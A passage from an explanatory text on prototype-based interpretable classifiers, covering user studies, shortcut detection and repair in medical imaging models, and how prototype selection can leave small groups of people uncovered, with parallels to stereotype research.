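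The task is harder when both classes consist of ordinary sentences. Das and colleagues tested this with ProtoTEx, their propaganda detector, which explains each decision by displaying five training sentences. Participants saw a new sentence with those five and predicted whether the network would label it as propaganda. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for participants who saw five random sentences and 40% for random guessing among the five answer options, one of which was "no idea". Participants predicted the network's answer 57% of the time when the network was right but only 43% when it was wrong, which is when understanding it would have been most useful.

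### Making better decisions

Das and colleagues also asked participants to detect propaganda themselves, because an explanation that is hard to follow can still help a person reach the right decision. They collected 540 responses across the two tasks, which used 20 sentences. The network had classified half of them correctly, and the researchers warned participants of this to discourage blind trust.

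Unaided participants were right 59% of the time. Showing participants five randomly chosen sentences as examples lowered this to 44%. The effect of ProtoTEx's examples depended on whether the network was right. When participants saw both the examples and the prediction, they were right 84% of the time if the network was correct and 26% if it was wrong. With the examples alone, they were right 38% of the time when the network was wrong.

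From these two extremes one can estimate when the help pays off. If a network is right in a share *a* of cases, participants who see its predictions and examples should be right about

26 + 58*a* per cent

of the time. This exceeds the unaided 59% once the network is right in about 57% of cases. Das and colleagues also calculated results for a network that is right 75% of the time by resampling their data, and participants then reached 67%. That is better than working alone, but worse than accepting every prediction, which would have given 75%. The examples did not enable people to pick out enough of the network's mistakes to make up for the correct predictions they rejected.

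The study had no group that saw the prediction without the examples, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the examples. The most encouraging medical result has the same limitation. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a prototype network that sorts EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Doctors use EEGs in intensive care because seizures there may have no visible signs, and each further hour of seizures raises the risk of disability or death.

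The network learned from recordings of 2,711 patients, and each of its prototypes is a real recording. Some prototypes represent a single pattern and others a state between two patterns, because many recordings don't clearly belong to one class. Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of whom was an EEG expert. They classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. The researchers randomly chose who would get help first.

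Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with help, and all eight participants improved. They also took longer, averaging 32 seconds per recording compared with 25 without help. They may have spent the extra time comparing the recording with the prototype, or just reading a fuller screen.

The help was always one similar prototype shown together with a bar chart of the network's predicted probabilities, so the bar chart alone might have produced most of the gain. We also can't tell from the 71% whether people using the network did better than the network would have done alone. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%, but it would rise whenever people follow the same advice, good or bad.

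Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed. In the whole collection, two raters agreed on the label only 52% of the time on average, so the study left out the cases in which a doctor would most want a second opinion. The researchers also acknowledge that a clinician must still infer which features of a recording made it similar to the prototype, such as the height of its peaks or the distance between them. Even so, the study is rare evidence that medical staff make better decisions with a prototype network than without help.

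### Liking an explanation

All seven people who answered a survey after the EEG study felt that the round with help had improved their ability to identify the patterns. Only three felt the same about the round without help. They had little basis for judging their improvement because they had received no feedback on their answers.

Participants in HIVE also valued explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Yet these explanations had led them to believe most of the wrong predictions they saw.

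A study of heart recordings shows that the explanations people prefer do not always come from the better classifier. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) first learns a large bank of prototypes from electrocardiograms (ECGs) without using diagnoses. For each diagnosis, it chooses the prototypes whose similarity scores differ most between patients with and without that diagnosis, relative to how much the scores normally vary. It then projects these prototypes onto real recordings from patients with the diagnosis. The comparison network learns its prototypes directly from the diagnoses, as ProtoPNet does.

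Seven final-year medical students, who didn't know which network had produced which explanation, judged 20 cases covering four diagnoses. They rated 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the other network. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches with the patient's recording convincing, compared with 67.9% for the other network. Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both questions.

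The network the students preferred was slightly worse at diagnosis. On the full collection, it ranked a recording with a given condition above one without it 88.1% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% for the other network. Song and colleagues suggest that training on the diagnoses selects patterns that separate the classes well but don't look typical of any of them. A version of ProtoSSL with further training reached 91.1%, but the students did not rate it.

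Both networks had diagnosed all 20 cases correctly, so the students' ratings can't be used to tell whether ProtoSSL's examples would help anyone notice a wrong diagnosis. More convincing examples could even make people more likely to accept one.

Users of medical software don't always prefer prototypes. *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced* (Geerdink, 2025) describes an interface for reading medical images that offered four models, including two versions of PIP-Net. Its users preferred YOLO, a model that finds objects in an image without comparing them with prototypes.

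### Finding faults in medical data

Prototypes have worked better for checking a classifier before anyone relies on it. A developer can look through all the prototypes and ask whether each one should count. This is easier than judging whether a single answer is right, because the developer can see that a label in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant without knowing the correct diagnosis.

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, applied PIP-Net to skin lesion images, public bone X-rays, and hip X-rays and ankle X-rays from a Dutch hospital. The model's scoring sheet was short enough to read for all four collections.

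| Images | Accuracy (%) | Abnormal images recognised (%) | Normal images recognised (%) | Prototypes in use | Average found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 94.1 | 67.0 | 97.7 | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bones, various | 82.1 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hips | 94.0 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankles | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 29 | 2.5 |

For skin lesions, "abnormal" means malignant. The network missed a third of the malignant lesions, but its overall accuracy was still 94.1% because benign lesions make up 88% of the test images.

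In the skin-lesion collection, about half of the photographs of benign lesions include a coloured oval patch for calibrating colours, while none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore label thousands of images correctly by finding the patch, without examining the skin. This well-known shortcut is similar to the compression traces in the bird photographs, but far easier to see. PIP-Net learned prototypes that show the patch itself and add points for "benign". A person can recognise this mistake without medical training. It could be dangerous, because if a clinic placed such a patch next to a malignant lesion, the network would count it as evidence that the lesion was harmless.

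Ordinary testing would not expose this fault. The test images come from the same collection, so the chart predicts the right answer there too and raises the measured accuracy.

The X-rays contained problems that the researchers had not planted or selected for. One prototype for ankle fractures showed plaster casts and splints. Patients with a cast have usually had their fracture diagnosed already, and the hospital's follow-up images should not have been in the collection. Another prototype showed text in the upper right corner of some hip X-rays. In the public collection, rotated text counted as evidence for a normal bone. A prototype of metal implants led the researchers to an image in the same collection that was wrongly labelled as normal.

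PIP-Net learns its first set of prototypes without labels, so they include markers, tags and background that don't affect its later answers. Nauta and colleagues suggest using these prototypes to check whether anything that identifies a patient remains in the images.

Many of the other prototypes made medical sense. A trauma surgeon helped to compare the ankle and hip prototypes with the medical literature, and most of their locations were medically relevant, though some were not. One of the most important ankle prototypes corresponded to a fracture type in the standard Weber classification, and another marked the tip of the inner ankle bone, where fractures are common. The network had learned these from labels that indicated only whether there was a fracture.

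A prototype can look sensible and still not suit a user's purpose. Most of the public collection's prototypes for "abnormal" show plates, screws and artificial joints, which is correct by the collection's definition, since it counts metal hardware as abnormal. But a hospital that wanted to detect new fractures would see from these prototypes that the network had mostly learned something else.

Elhadri and colleagues report that prototype networks for medical images often learn many irrelevant prototypes, and that the region displayed for a prototype may not match the part of the image that matters. A misplaced region could make a sound prototype look faulty or hide a real fault.

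### Removing a prototype and keeping it out

Nauta and colleagues distinguish repairs to the data, to the training and to the finished classifier. For the ankle X-rays, repairing the data is enough. A program can list every image that contains the prototype for casts, and the developer can remove those images and train the network again. This doesn't work for the skin lesions, because removing every image with a chart would discard half of the benign examples.

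With PIP-Net, a person can instead disable a prototype by setting its weight to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a malignant lesion gets 6 points for "benign" from a coloured chart, 1 point for "benign" from an even skin tone, and 3 points for "malignant" from an irregular border. The network classifies the lesion as benign, by 7 points to 3. With the chart's prototype disabled, it classifies the lesion as malignant, by 3 points to 1.

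PIP-Net has no negative weights, so disabling a prototype for "benign" lowers the "benign" score in some images and leaves the "malignant" score unchanged. Any answer that changes must therefore move away from "benign". Disabling the prototype can help the network detect more malignant lesions, but it can also cause false alarms for benign lesions that the network had recognised only by their chart. Training did little to teach the network what those lesions look like, because the chart was enough to classify them.

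Disabling a prototype changes nothing else in the network, so no other prototype can take over its role. The person still has to find every prototype that responds to the chart, since one may show its edge and another its centre. The shortcut can also come back if the developer later trains the network further on the same images, because the chart is still in half of the benign photographs and training will again reward any prototype that moves towards it.

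ProtoPDebug, by Andrea Bontempelli and colleagues, is designed to prevent this in ProtoPNet. A person looks at each prototype together with the training images it matches best and marks it as one to keep or one to forget. The program stores the rejected patches and trains the network again with an extra penalty, which in simplified form is

λ × max s(p, f)

Here s(p, f) is the similarity score between a prototype p of the class and a rejected patch f, and the maximum is taken over all pairs. The penalty rises as soon as any prototype of that class approaches a rejected patch, so a new prototype can't simply replace the old one. A second penalty discourages the loss of prototypes the person wants to keep. The person judges only a few patches per class rather than marking up the whole training set.

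IAIA-BL, a 2021 mammography model that Barnett and colleagues describe as an interpretable classifier for breast masses, uses doctors' knowledge earlier, during training. It extends ProtoPNet with a training penalty based on experts' detailed markings. The penalty discourages prototypes from responding outside the parts of the image that a radiologist considers relevant, for example to a label in the corner of the mammogram, even if that label is predictive. Nauta and colleagues call such expert markings complex, time-consuming and often unfeasible, which is their main reason for editing the finished network instead.

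Retraining also makes a person who rejects a prototype wait to see the result, and they may then find a new fault. *Proto-RSet*, the framework in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), shortens the wait to seconds. It calculates in advance a large part of a ProtoPNet's Rashomon set, which contains all the models that perform about equally well on the same data. When the person rejects a prototype, the program looks for a network in the set that doesn't use it.

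According to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, the resulting networks met all of the users' requirements and stayed accurate on several data sets, including when the feedback came from real users. In a case study on skin lesions, reasonable feedback improved accuracy. Other changes could not be made without losing accuracy, and the program could warn the user of this beforehand. Proto-RSet covers only part of the Rashomon set, so a network that allows such a change without the loss might still exist outside that part.

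The warning is useful when a person wants to delete a prototype that matters. People reject prototypes because of how they look, and the workers in Davoodi and colleagues' experiments would have objected to most of ProtoPNet's strongest matches. Some of those matches may still contain information the network needs.

But a tool that accepts only edits that don't reduce accuracy can preserve a shortcut. If the images used to measure accuracy include the coloured charts, a network that ignores the charts may well score lower than one that relies on them, and the tool would then reject the edit that a clinic most needs. A fair test of the repair requires images in which the presence of a chart does not indicate the diagnosis. These can be made, for instance, by adding charts to photographs of malignant lesions or covering them in photographs of benign ones.

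Another approach has people rate prototypes and trains a second model to predict their ratings. The program then uses the predictions to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues caution that both this method and ProtoPDebug depend on prototypes with a clear meaning. If a prototype responds to a chart in some images and to an uneven border in others, people cannot remove the shortcut without also removing evidence of cancer.

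### Faults that nobody knows about yet

Nauta and colleagues chose the skin-lesion images because earlier researchers had reported the coloured charts. Their work shows that prototypes can display a known fault and let a person switch it off. The casts and the corner text are better evidence that prototypes can help people find an unexpected fault, but the people who found them had built the classifier and had a surgeon's help. None of these studies compared how many hidden faults one group of clinicians found with prototypes and another found with heat maps or only the images.

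There is also little evidence on how an edit affects patients' diagnoses. To test this, the same doctors would need to use the classifier before and after the edit, on images from a hospital that took no part in the training. The EEG study included recordings from a second hospital, where the network's average ranking accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.85, but it did not test whether users could find the cause of the drop or correct it.

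The coloured chart was easy to catch because it occupies one place in the photograph and looks nothing like skin. Looking through the prototypes would help much less with a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner.

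## Which people become the prototypes

A missing prototype is much harder to notice than one that shouldn't be there, such as the coloured chart among the skin lesions. When the cases are people, a missing prototype can leave a whole group without an example, so that the classifier compares members of that group with people unlike them.

### Ten applicants far from the prototype

Suppose a lender's program compares loan applicants by a single measure. Of 100 suitable applicants, who would repay, 90 score 2 and 10 score 8. All 100 unsuitable applicants score 6. The program stores one suitable applicant who scores 2 and one unsuitable applicant who scores 6 as its prototypes, then gives each applicant the class of the prototype with the closer score.

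| Applicants | Number | Distance to suitable prototype | Distance to unsuitable prototype | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, score 2 | 90 | 0 | 4 | Accept |
| Suitable, score 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 | Reject |
| Unsuitable, score 6 | 100 | 4 | 0 | Reject |

The program is right about 190 of the 200 applicants, an accuracy of 95%. But it rejects all ten suitable applicants who score 8, and the lender tells each of them that they resemble an unsuitable person. That explanation is faithful, because the unsuitable prototype is the nearer one. The classifier is at fault because it has no prototype of a suitable person with a high score. Adding a second suitable prototype at 8 corrects all ten errors, since those applicants are then at distance 0 from a prototype of their own class.

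If a prototype covers everyone of its own class within one point, the first version covers 90% of suitable applicants: all of the larger group and none of the smaller. Overall accuracy is still 95%, because the ten people it misses are only 5% of all applicants. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, is also 95%, because the program is right about 90% of the suitable applicants and 100% of the unsuitable ones. The problem shows only in a separate figure for the smaller group.

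The explanation can also be flawed when the classifier's decisions are correct. Suppose an opaque model correctly accepted all 100 suitable applicants, and a post-hoc method picked one accepted person at 2 to illustrate the model's decisions. The ten would get their loans, but the example used to explain the decision would be very different from them.

### What determines coverage

Any method that minimises average distance will place a single prototype for the suitable class in the larger group. The average squared distance from the suitable applicants is 3.6 with the prototype at 2 and 32.4 with it at 8. Bien and Tibshirani's method can add prototypes, but each one carries a penalty of λ. A second prototype at 8 covers ten more people, so the method adds it only if λ is below 10.

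More prototypes don't guarantee better coverage, because several may represent the same thing. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* describes a test of ProtoPNet on images of breast tissue with one, two and ten prototypes per class. Accuracy stayed around 85%. With ten per class, only two in each class were distinct, and those for malignant tissue showed nothing medically relevant.

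Pruning can remove a prototype that a small group needs. The 30 cases closest to the prototype at 8 would be the ten suitable applicants and 20 unsuitable ones. A rule like ProtoPNet's that checked those 30 cases might discard the prototype because it matches both classes.

Projection can only choose prototypes from people in the training sample. Garcia, Dosenbach and Kelly (2024), in *BrainQCNet*, trained ProtoPNet to recognise brain scans spoiled by blurring and other faults. All 2,000 prototypes came from slices of 60 scans. Random rotations and distortions turned 9,000 slices into 270,000 training images but added no new people. The 30 poor scans all had the worst possible rating for every type of fault, so no prototype came from a mildly blurred scan. The network still recognised 91.4% of the substandard scans and 82.4% of the good ones in a separate collection of 2,141, perhaps because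 blurring looks much the same in different heads. Such a narrow sample would be riskier for diagnosing patients.

Developers may narrow the choice further for good reasons. Barnett and colleagues let an EEG recording become a prototype only if at least 20 experts had labelled it, which left 10,641 candidates out of 50,697 recordings. This makes the prototypes' labels more reliable, but it excludes patients whose recordings were labelled by fewer experts.

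Dermatology image collections typically contain too many images of lighter skin and few of darker skin, according to *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025). One widely used collection, Fitzpatrick17k, has 11,060 images of light skin and 4,949 of dark skin (*CIRCLe*, 2022). If a program drew prototypes at random from these images, about 69% would show light skin.

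Finally, coverage depends on how the network measures distance. Suppose the network learned to represent each loan applicant by how far their score is from 5. The suitable applicants, who score 2 or 8, would all be three points away, and the unsuitable ones would be one point away. The network would place every suitable applicant in the same place, so one prototype would cover them all. Training only weakly favors this representation, because it adds just ten correct answers.

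Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) warn in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that standard distance measures fail to capture which cases are functionally alike in tables that mix numbers with categories. Song and colleagues suggest that training without labels favours patterns that recur in the data. Such training may therefore not help small groups, which supply few of these patterns.

### Results for groups of people

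Few studies of medical prototype networks report results by skin tone, sex or age. Barnett and colleagues break down their main results by EEG pattern and by hospital. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025), about a prototype model that detects signs of epilepsy, lists 841 males and 921 females in its data, but its main comparison gives only one overall accuracy figure per model.

The closest available figures for skin lesions concern rare diagnoses. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) compares ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on three collections.

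| Collection | ProtoPNet, accuracy (%) | ProtoPNet, balanced accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 73.5 |
| ISIC 2019 | 76.5 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 68.0 |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 72.0 | 60.0 |

Balanced accuracy is lower in every case, so both networks do worse on the rarer diagnoses. The gap is 9.5 to 12 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 8.5 to 12 for ResNet-50. Prototypes therefore seem to add little to a problem that ordinary networks already have.

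The evidence on sex and skin tone also comes from ordinary networks. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested one on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which 65.6% of the scans are of men. The network ranked a scan with a given finding above one without it 85.3% of the time for men and 79.8% for women. Among scans without the finding, it raised false alarms for 43% of women's and 20% of men's. It also did better on men in the other collections. Under-representation is a plausible cause, but these comparisons can't rule out others.

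Broad categories can hide part of an accuracy gap between groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) sorted patients by skin tone into three groups and then into six. Across three networks, the gap was 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points with three groups and 10.3 to 11.5 with six. Some increase is expected, because a broad group's accuracy is an average over its parts and small groups give noisier figures. Even so, reporting only three groups would have missed 28% to 56% of the six-group gap, depending on the network.

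### Prototypes and criticisms

A program can also search for poorly represented people without knowing which group they belong to. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents MMD-critic, which selects prototypes from a data set and then selects "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent poorly.

The first three letters stand for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. Here the collections are the whole data set and the selected prototypes. The method needs a similarity measure that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains, the squared discrepancy then consists of three averages:

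MMD² = A − 2B + C

A is the average similarity among all the cases, B the average similarity between the cases and the prototypes, and C the average similarity among the prototypes. A is fixed, so a good selection has a high B (the prototypes resemble many cases) and a low C (they don't repeat one another). The program starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the case that lowers the discrepancy most.

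This procedure is slow to select anyone from the small group of the 100 suitable applicants. Assume that applicants with the same score have a similarity of 1 and that those six points apart have a similarity of 0. One prototype at 2 gives a discrepancy of 0.82 − 1.8 + 1, or 0.02. Adding one at 8 raises it to 0.32, because the small group would then supply half of the prototypes but only a tenth of the people. The discrepancy is lowest when the prototypes are in the same proportions as the data, so the procedure keeps adding people who score 2. Adding someone who scores 8 does not lower the discrepancy until the sixth prototype.

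The weights in ProtoDash avoid this delay. Under the formula in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), a prototype at 2 with a weight of 0.9 and one at 8 with a weight of 0.1 reduce the discrepancy to exactly zero. The small group gets the second prototype, whose weight shows how few people it represents.

MMD-critic relies on criticisms instead. For each case x, it calculates

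f(x) = average similarity of x to all cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes

and selects cases for which f(x) is far from zero in either direction. With one prototype at 2, f is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for an applicant at 8 and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for an applicant at 2. The two are tied, because the prototype over-represents one group by as much as it under-represents the other. The method also penalises criticisms that resemble each other, so if it chooses two, one of them must be an applicant who scores 8.

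A reader who sees that person learns that the class is more varied than its prototype. The ten applicants don't benefit directly, because the classifier doesn't use criticisms to make decisions. Criticisms also don't always point to a neglected group. In photographs of dog breeds, MMD-critic selected a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Among photographs of patients, it might select poorly lit ones.

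Kim and colleagues tested the method on four people, all men. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new image to assign to one of them. Every participant used all four kinds of display and answered 18 questions that counted. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, reproduce the results.

| Images shown for each group | Correct answers (%) | Minutes per question |
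|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5 | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75 | 1.04 |
| Random selection of the same size | 55 | 1.31 |
| All images | 56 | 1.86 |

Selected images appear to have helped, but with four participants the advantage of adding criticisms could easily be due to chance. In the published NIPS reviews (2016), one reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked as well. Another objected that Kim and colleagues had not compared their method with existing ways to find outliers. The study also measured how well people understood groups of animals, so it doesn't show whether criticisms would help someone notice that a classifier treats a group of people badly.

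### More prototypes, or fairer ones

The obvious remedy is to store more prototypes and make them differ. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, To, Wilson and colleagues (2025) do this without knowing who belongs to which group. They train an ordinary network, freeze it and replace its last layer with several small classifiers, each with one prototype per class. A penalty keeps the prototypes of a class from pointing in similar directions in latent space, and each classifier trains on a different random sample with equal numbers from every class. On nine datasets, including photographs of faces and the CheXpert X-rays, the method was often more accurate than earlier ones for the worst-served group. This is some of the best evidence that extra prototypes can help small groups, though To and colleagues designed the method to improve accuracy, not to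 explain decisions.

The decision also depends on how a program combines prototypes. To and colleagues average the probabilities from their small classifiers. Suppose one classifier compares loan applicants with prototypes at 2 and 6, and another with prototypes at 8 and 6. If they turn distances into probabilities with a softmax, the first gives an applicant at 8 a 2% chance of being suitable and the second gives 88%. The average is 45%, so the program still rejects all ten, although it would accept them if it used only the nearest prototype.

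More prototypes also mean more for a person to inspect. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that highly accurate methods often produce more prototypes than a lay reader can hold in working memory, which they put at about seven items. Elhadri and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to find the best number. A large set is less of a problem for an applicant, who needs only the few prototypes that affected one decision, than for an auditor, who has to check them all.

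Developers could at least report coverage for each group. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) shows how such a report can reveal differences between groups, although it studies the features used to describe people, not prototypes. Keeping only features above a 2% prevalence threshold preserved 93.5% of the majority's features on average, but 70.8% of one minority's. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe formal measures of prototype coverage as still "in their infancy". A report should count only prototypes of the person's own class. Otherwise, with a radius of two points, the unsuitable prototype at 6 would appear to cover the ten applicants it causes the program to reject.

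A developer can also build fairness into the selection. Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2019), in *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization*, require a set number of prototypes from each demographic group. Within those quotas, their fast approximate method tries to minimise the largest distance between any person and the nearest prototype. *Diverse Data Selection under Fairness Constraints* (2020) describes quotas that are equal or that match each group's share of the population. Gadekar (2024), in *Fair Clustering for Data Summarization*, sets minimum numbers instead and lets the program choose only from an approved list, which would suit a hospital that may display only consenting patients. He also measures how much the quotas worsen the fit.

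Minimising the largest distance protects small groups even without quotas. With two prototypes for the suitable applicants, the best choice is one at 2 and one at 8, however few people score 8. But if one suitable applicant's score is mistyped as 80, that record becomes one of the two prototypes, and either the ninety people who score 2 or the ten who score 8 lose theirs.

Quotas can also fail to help the people who need them. Suppose that half of the suitable applicants at each score are women. A man and a woman who both score 2 satisfy an equal quota by sex, but the ten applicants at 8 still have no prototype. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025) applies a stricter condition to sets of rules, which must cover a given share of the whole population and of a protected group. If the required share were 90%, the man and woman at 2 would meet this condition too, because they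 cover 90% of suitable applicants and 90% of the women among them. The condition works only if somebody has identified the relevant group. *FairGLVQ* (2024), which adds a fairness term to the training of prototypes, also depends on which groups its developers decide to protect.

### People unlike any prototype

A classifier can also make no decision about someone far from every prototype, as PIP-Net can when no part of an image matches a prototype. If the lender's program refers applicants to a loan officer when they are more than one point from both prototypes, all ten applicants at 8 avoid automatic rejection, and the program classifies everyone else correctly.

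The program has to use distance for this because its predicted probability would give no warning. With a softmax over the distances, an applicant at 8 has a 98% probability of being unsuitable, and an applicant at 2 has the same probability of being suitable. The probabilities are equal because each applicant is four points closer to one prototype than to the other.

All the referrals fall on the small group, whose members must wait for an officer while the other suitable applicants are approved immediately. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines this burden under United Kingdom law, using hypothetical cases about credit and reoffending. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups with little or patchy data, so a threshold that looks neutral can send their members to manual review more often. They then face longer delays and depend more on the judgement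 of individual officers. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that accuracy gaps between groups can widen when a classifier answers only the cases it is confident about. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found that, on insurance data, a standard model's error for the minority group rose as the model answered fewer cases.

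Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and add a yellow flag to the uncertain ones. They consider this easier to defend in law because the officer still has the information in the prediction, but they are unsure whether it leads to better decisions. In the lender's case, the flagged predictions would be wrong for all ten applicants. An officer would decide better with a warning that the applicant is far from every suitable person on record.

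Neither a flag nor a manual review supplies the missing prototype. If the officer lends to some of the ten and they repay, the lender has evidence for adding a prototype at 8. If the officer rejects them all, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid, so it gets no new examples of suitable people who score 8.

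## How prototypes of people resemble stereotypes

The lender's program rejected ten suitable applicants because they were unlike the one suitable person it had stored. People make a similar mistake when they rely on a stereotype, and psychologists have explained stereotypes with the same two theories they use for other categories. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) summarises both. People may compare someone with a summary of the group's typical features, or with particular members they remember, and which members they remember depends on the situation.

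Like a person who stereotypes, a prototype-based classifier represents a group by a few stored cases and judges new people by how closely they resemble those cases. This similarity is too general to show that the classifier stereotypes people. Psychologists have described more specific faults in stereotypes, which can affect people who look typical of a group the most, leave out those who don't, exaggerate how the group differs from others, and hide the differences between its members. A classifier can have some of these faults without having them all.

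### Typical and atypical members

In *Looking Deathworthy* (2006), Eberhardt, Davies and colleagues examined whether Black defendants who looked more stereotypically Black were more likely to be sentenced to death. They used a database of more than 600 Philadelphia murder cases from 1979 to 1999 that had reached the stage where the death penalty was possible. In 44 of these cases, a Black man had been convicted of murdering a White victim. Fifty-one students rated photographs of these men from 1 to 11 by how stereotypically Black they looked, without knowing that the men were convicted murderers.

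The researchers then compared the men in the upper and lower halves of the ratings, controlling for six other factors, including the severity of the murder, the aggravating and mitigating circumstances and the defendant's attractiveness. They repeated the analysis for 118 cases with Black victims.

| Victim | Cases | Death sentences, less stereotypical half (%) | Death sentences, more stereotypical half (%) |
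|---|---|---|---|
| White | 44 | 24.4 | 57.5 |
| Black | 118 | 46.6 | 45.0 |

The percentages for cases with White victims seem to be adjusted for the other factors, since they don't match whole numbers of men. They correspond to roughly 5 and 13 death sentences among the 22 men in each half. The difference is barely statistically significant, so a few different verdicts could have changed the conclusion.

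When the victim was Black, the defendant's appearance made almost no difference. Eberhardt and colleagues had included extra death sentences in this sample, because only 27% of all 308 such cases had ended in one. They suggest that jurors pay more attention to race when a Black man has killed a White person, but they had no direct evidence of what the jurors were thinking.

If this result holds, men whom everyone places in the same racial group were treated differently depending on how closely they matched its stereotype. A similarity score also varies by degree. A classifier that produced harsher outcomes for faces closer to some prototype would affect some members of a racial group much more than others, and an audit that compared only racial group averages could miss most of the effect.

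People who match no prototype well may instead be overlooked. The hypothesis of "intersectional invisibility" in psychology is that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups are often overlooked as members of both. If the typical woman in someone's mind is White and the typical Black person is a man, a Black woman fits neither image. *The Development of Intersectional Social Prototypes* tested 249 children and adults, who sorted photographs of faces into women and men as fast as they could. In the first study, participants took longer to classify Black women as women than White or Asian women. This delay fits the hypothesis, but the test used only four photographs for each combination of race and gender, and recognising someone slowly is much less serious than overlooking them.

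A program can produce the same gap by following a reasonable rule. Suppose a data set contains 80 White women, 20 Black women and 30 Black men, and the program must choose at least one woman and one Black person as prototypes. A White woman and a Black man meet both requirements. If a prototype covers only people of the same race and sex, these two cover 80% of the women and 60% of the Black people, but none of the Black women.

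### Distinctive features and common ones

People stereotype the Irish as red-haired, though only 10% of them are. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with a ratio:

representativeness = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

A trait can be rare in a group and still be many times more common there than elsewhere. Bordalo and colleagues propose that the traits that come to mind most easily are those with the highest ratio of frequency in the group to frequency elsewhere, so people overestimate how common these traits are in the group.

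One version of the paper's model calculates each perceived share by raising the ratio to a power θ, multiplying the result by the true share, and rescaling so that all the shares add up to 100%. When θ is 0, people's beliefs are accurate. The paper gives no figure for red hair outside Ireland, so the 1% in the table is an assumption.

| Hair | Irish (%) | Others (%) | Ratio | Perceived Irish share, θ = 0.5 (%) | Perceived Irish share, θ = 1 (%) |
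|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 1 | 10 | 27 | 55 |
| Any other colour | 90 | 99 | 0.91 | 73 | 45 |

This error differs from confusing the share of Irish people who have red hair with the share of red-haired people who are Irish. That confusion would make people guess too low, because the Irish are such a small part of the world's population that they make up only a tiny share of red-haired people.

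The same ratio explains why people think of Florida's residents as elderly. Only about 17% are over 65, and the largest age group is 19 to 44, but Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of people over 65.

A stereotype of this kind depends on the comparison. If 10% of the comparison population also had red hair, the ratio for the Irish would be 1, and red hair would no longer stand out. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates shifted towards whatever the new comparison made distinctive. In surveys, American voters also exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, by amounts that varied with the ratio as the model predicts.

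ProtoPNet's separation cost resembles this ratio because it rewards prototypes that are far from the members of other classes. How far the resemblance goes can be worked out from the formulas, but the result is an inference, not an experimental finding. Suppose there are two classes of equal size and each prototype stands for a single trait. A photograph is at distance 0 from the prototype if the person has the trait and at distance 1 otherwise. If a share p of the class and a share q of the other class have the trait, the cluster and separation costs for that prototype add up to

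λ₁(1 − p) − λ₂(1 − q)

This sum is lowest when λ₁p − λ₂q is highest. Training therefore favors a large weighted difference between the two shares, whereas stereotypes in Bordalo and colleagues' model depend on the ratio of the shares. The next table compares three traits. All its figures are invented except the share of Irish people with red hair.

| Trait | Class, p (%) | Others, q (%) | Ratio p/q | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 | λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 |
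|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red hair | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| Freckles | 70 | 40 | 1.75 | 30 | 66 |
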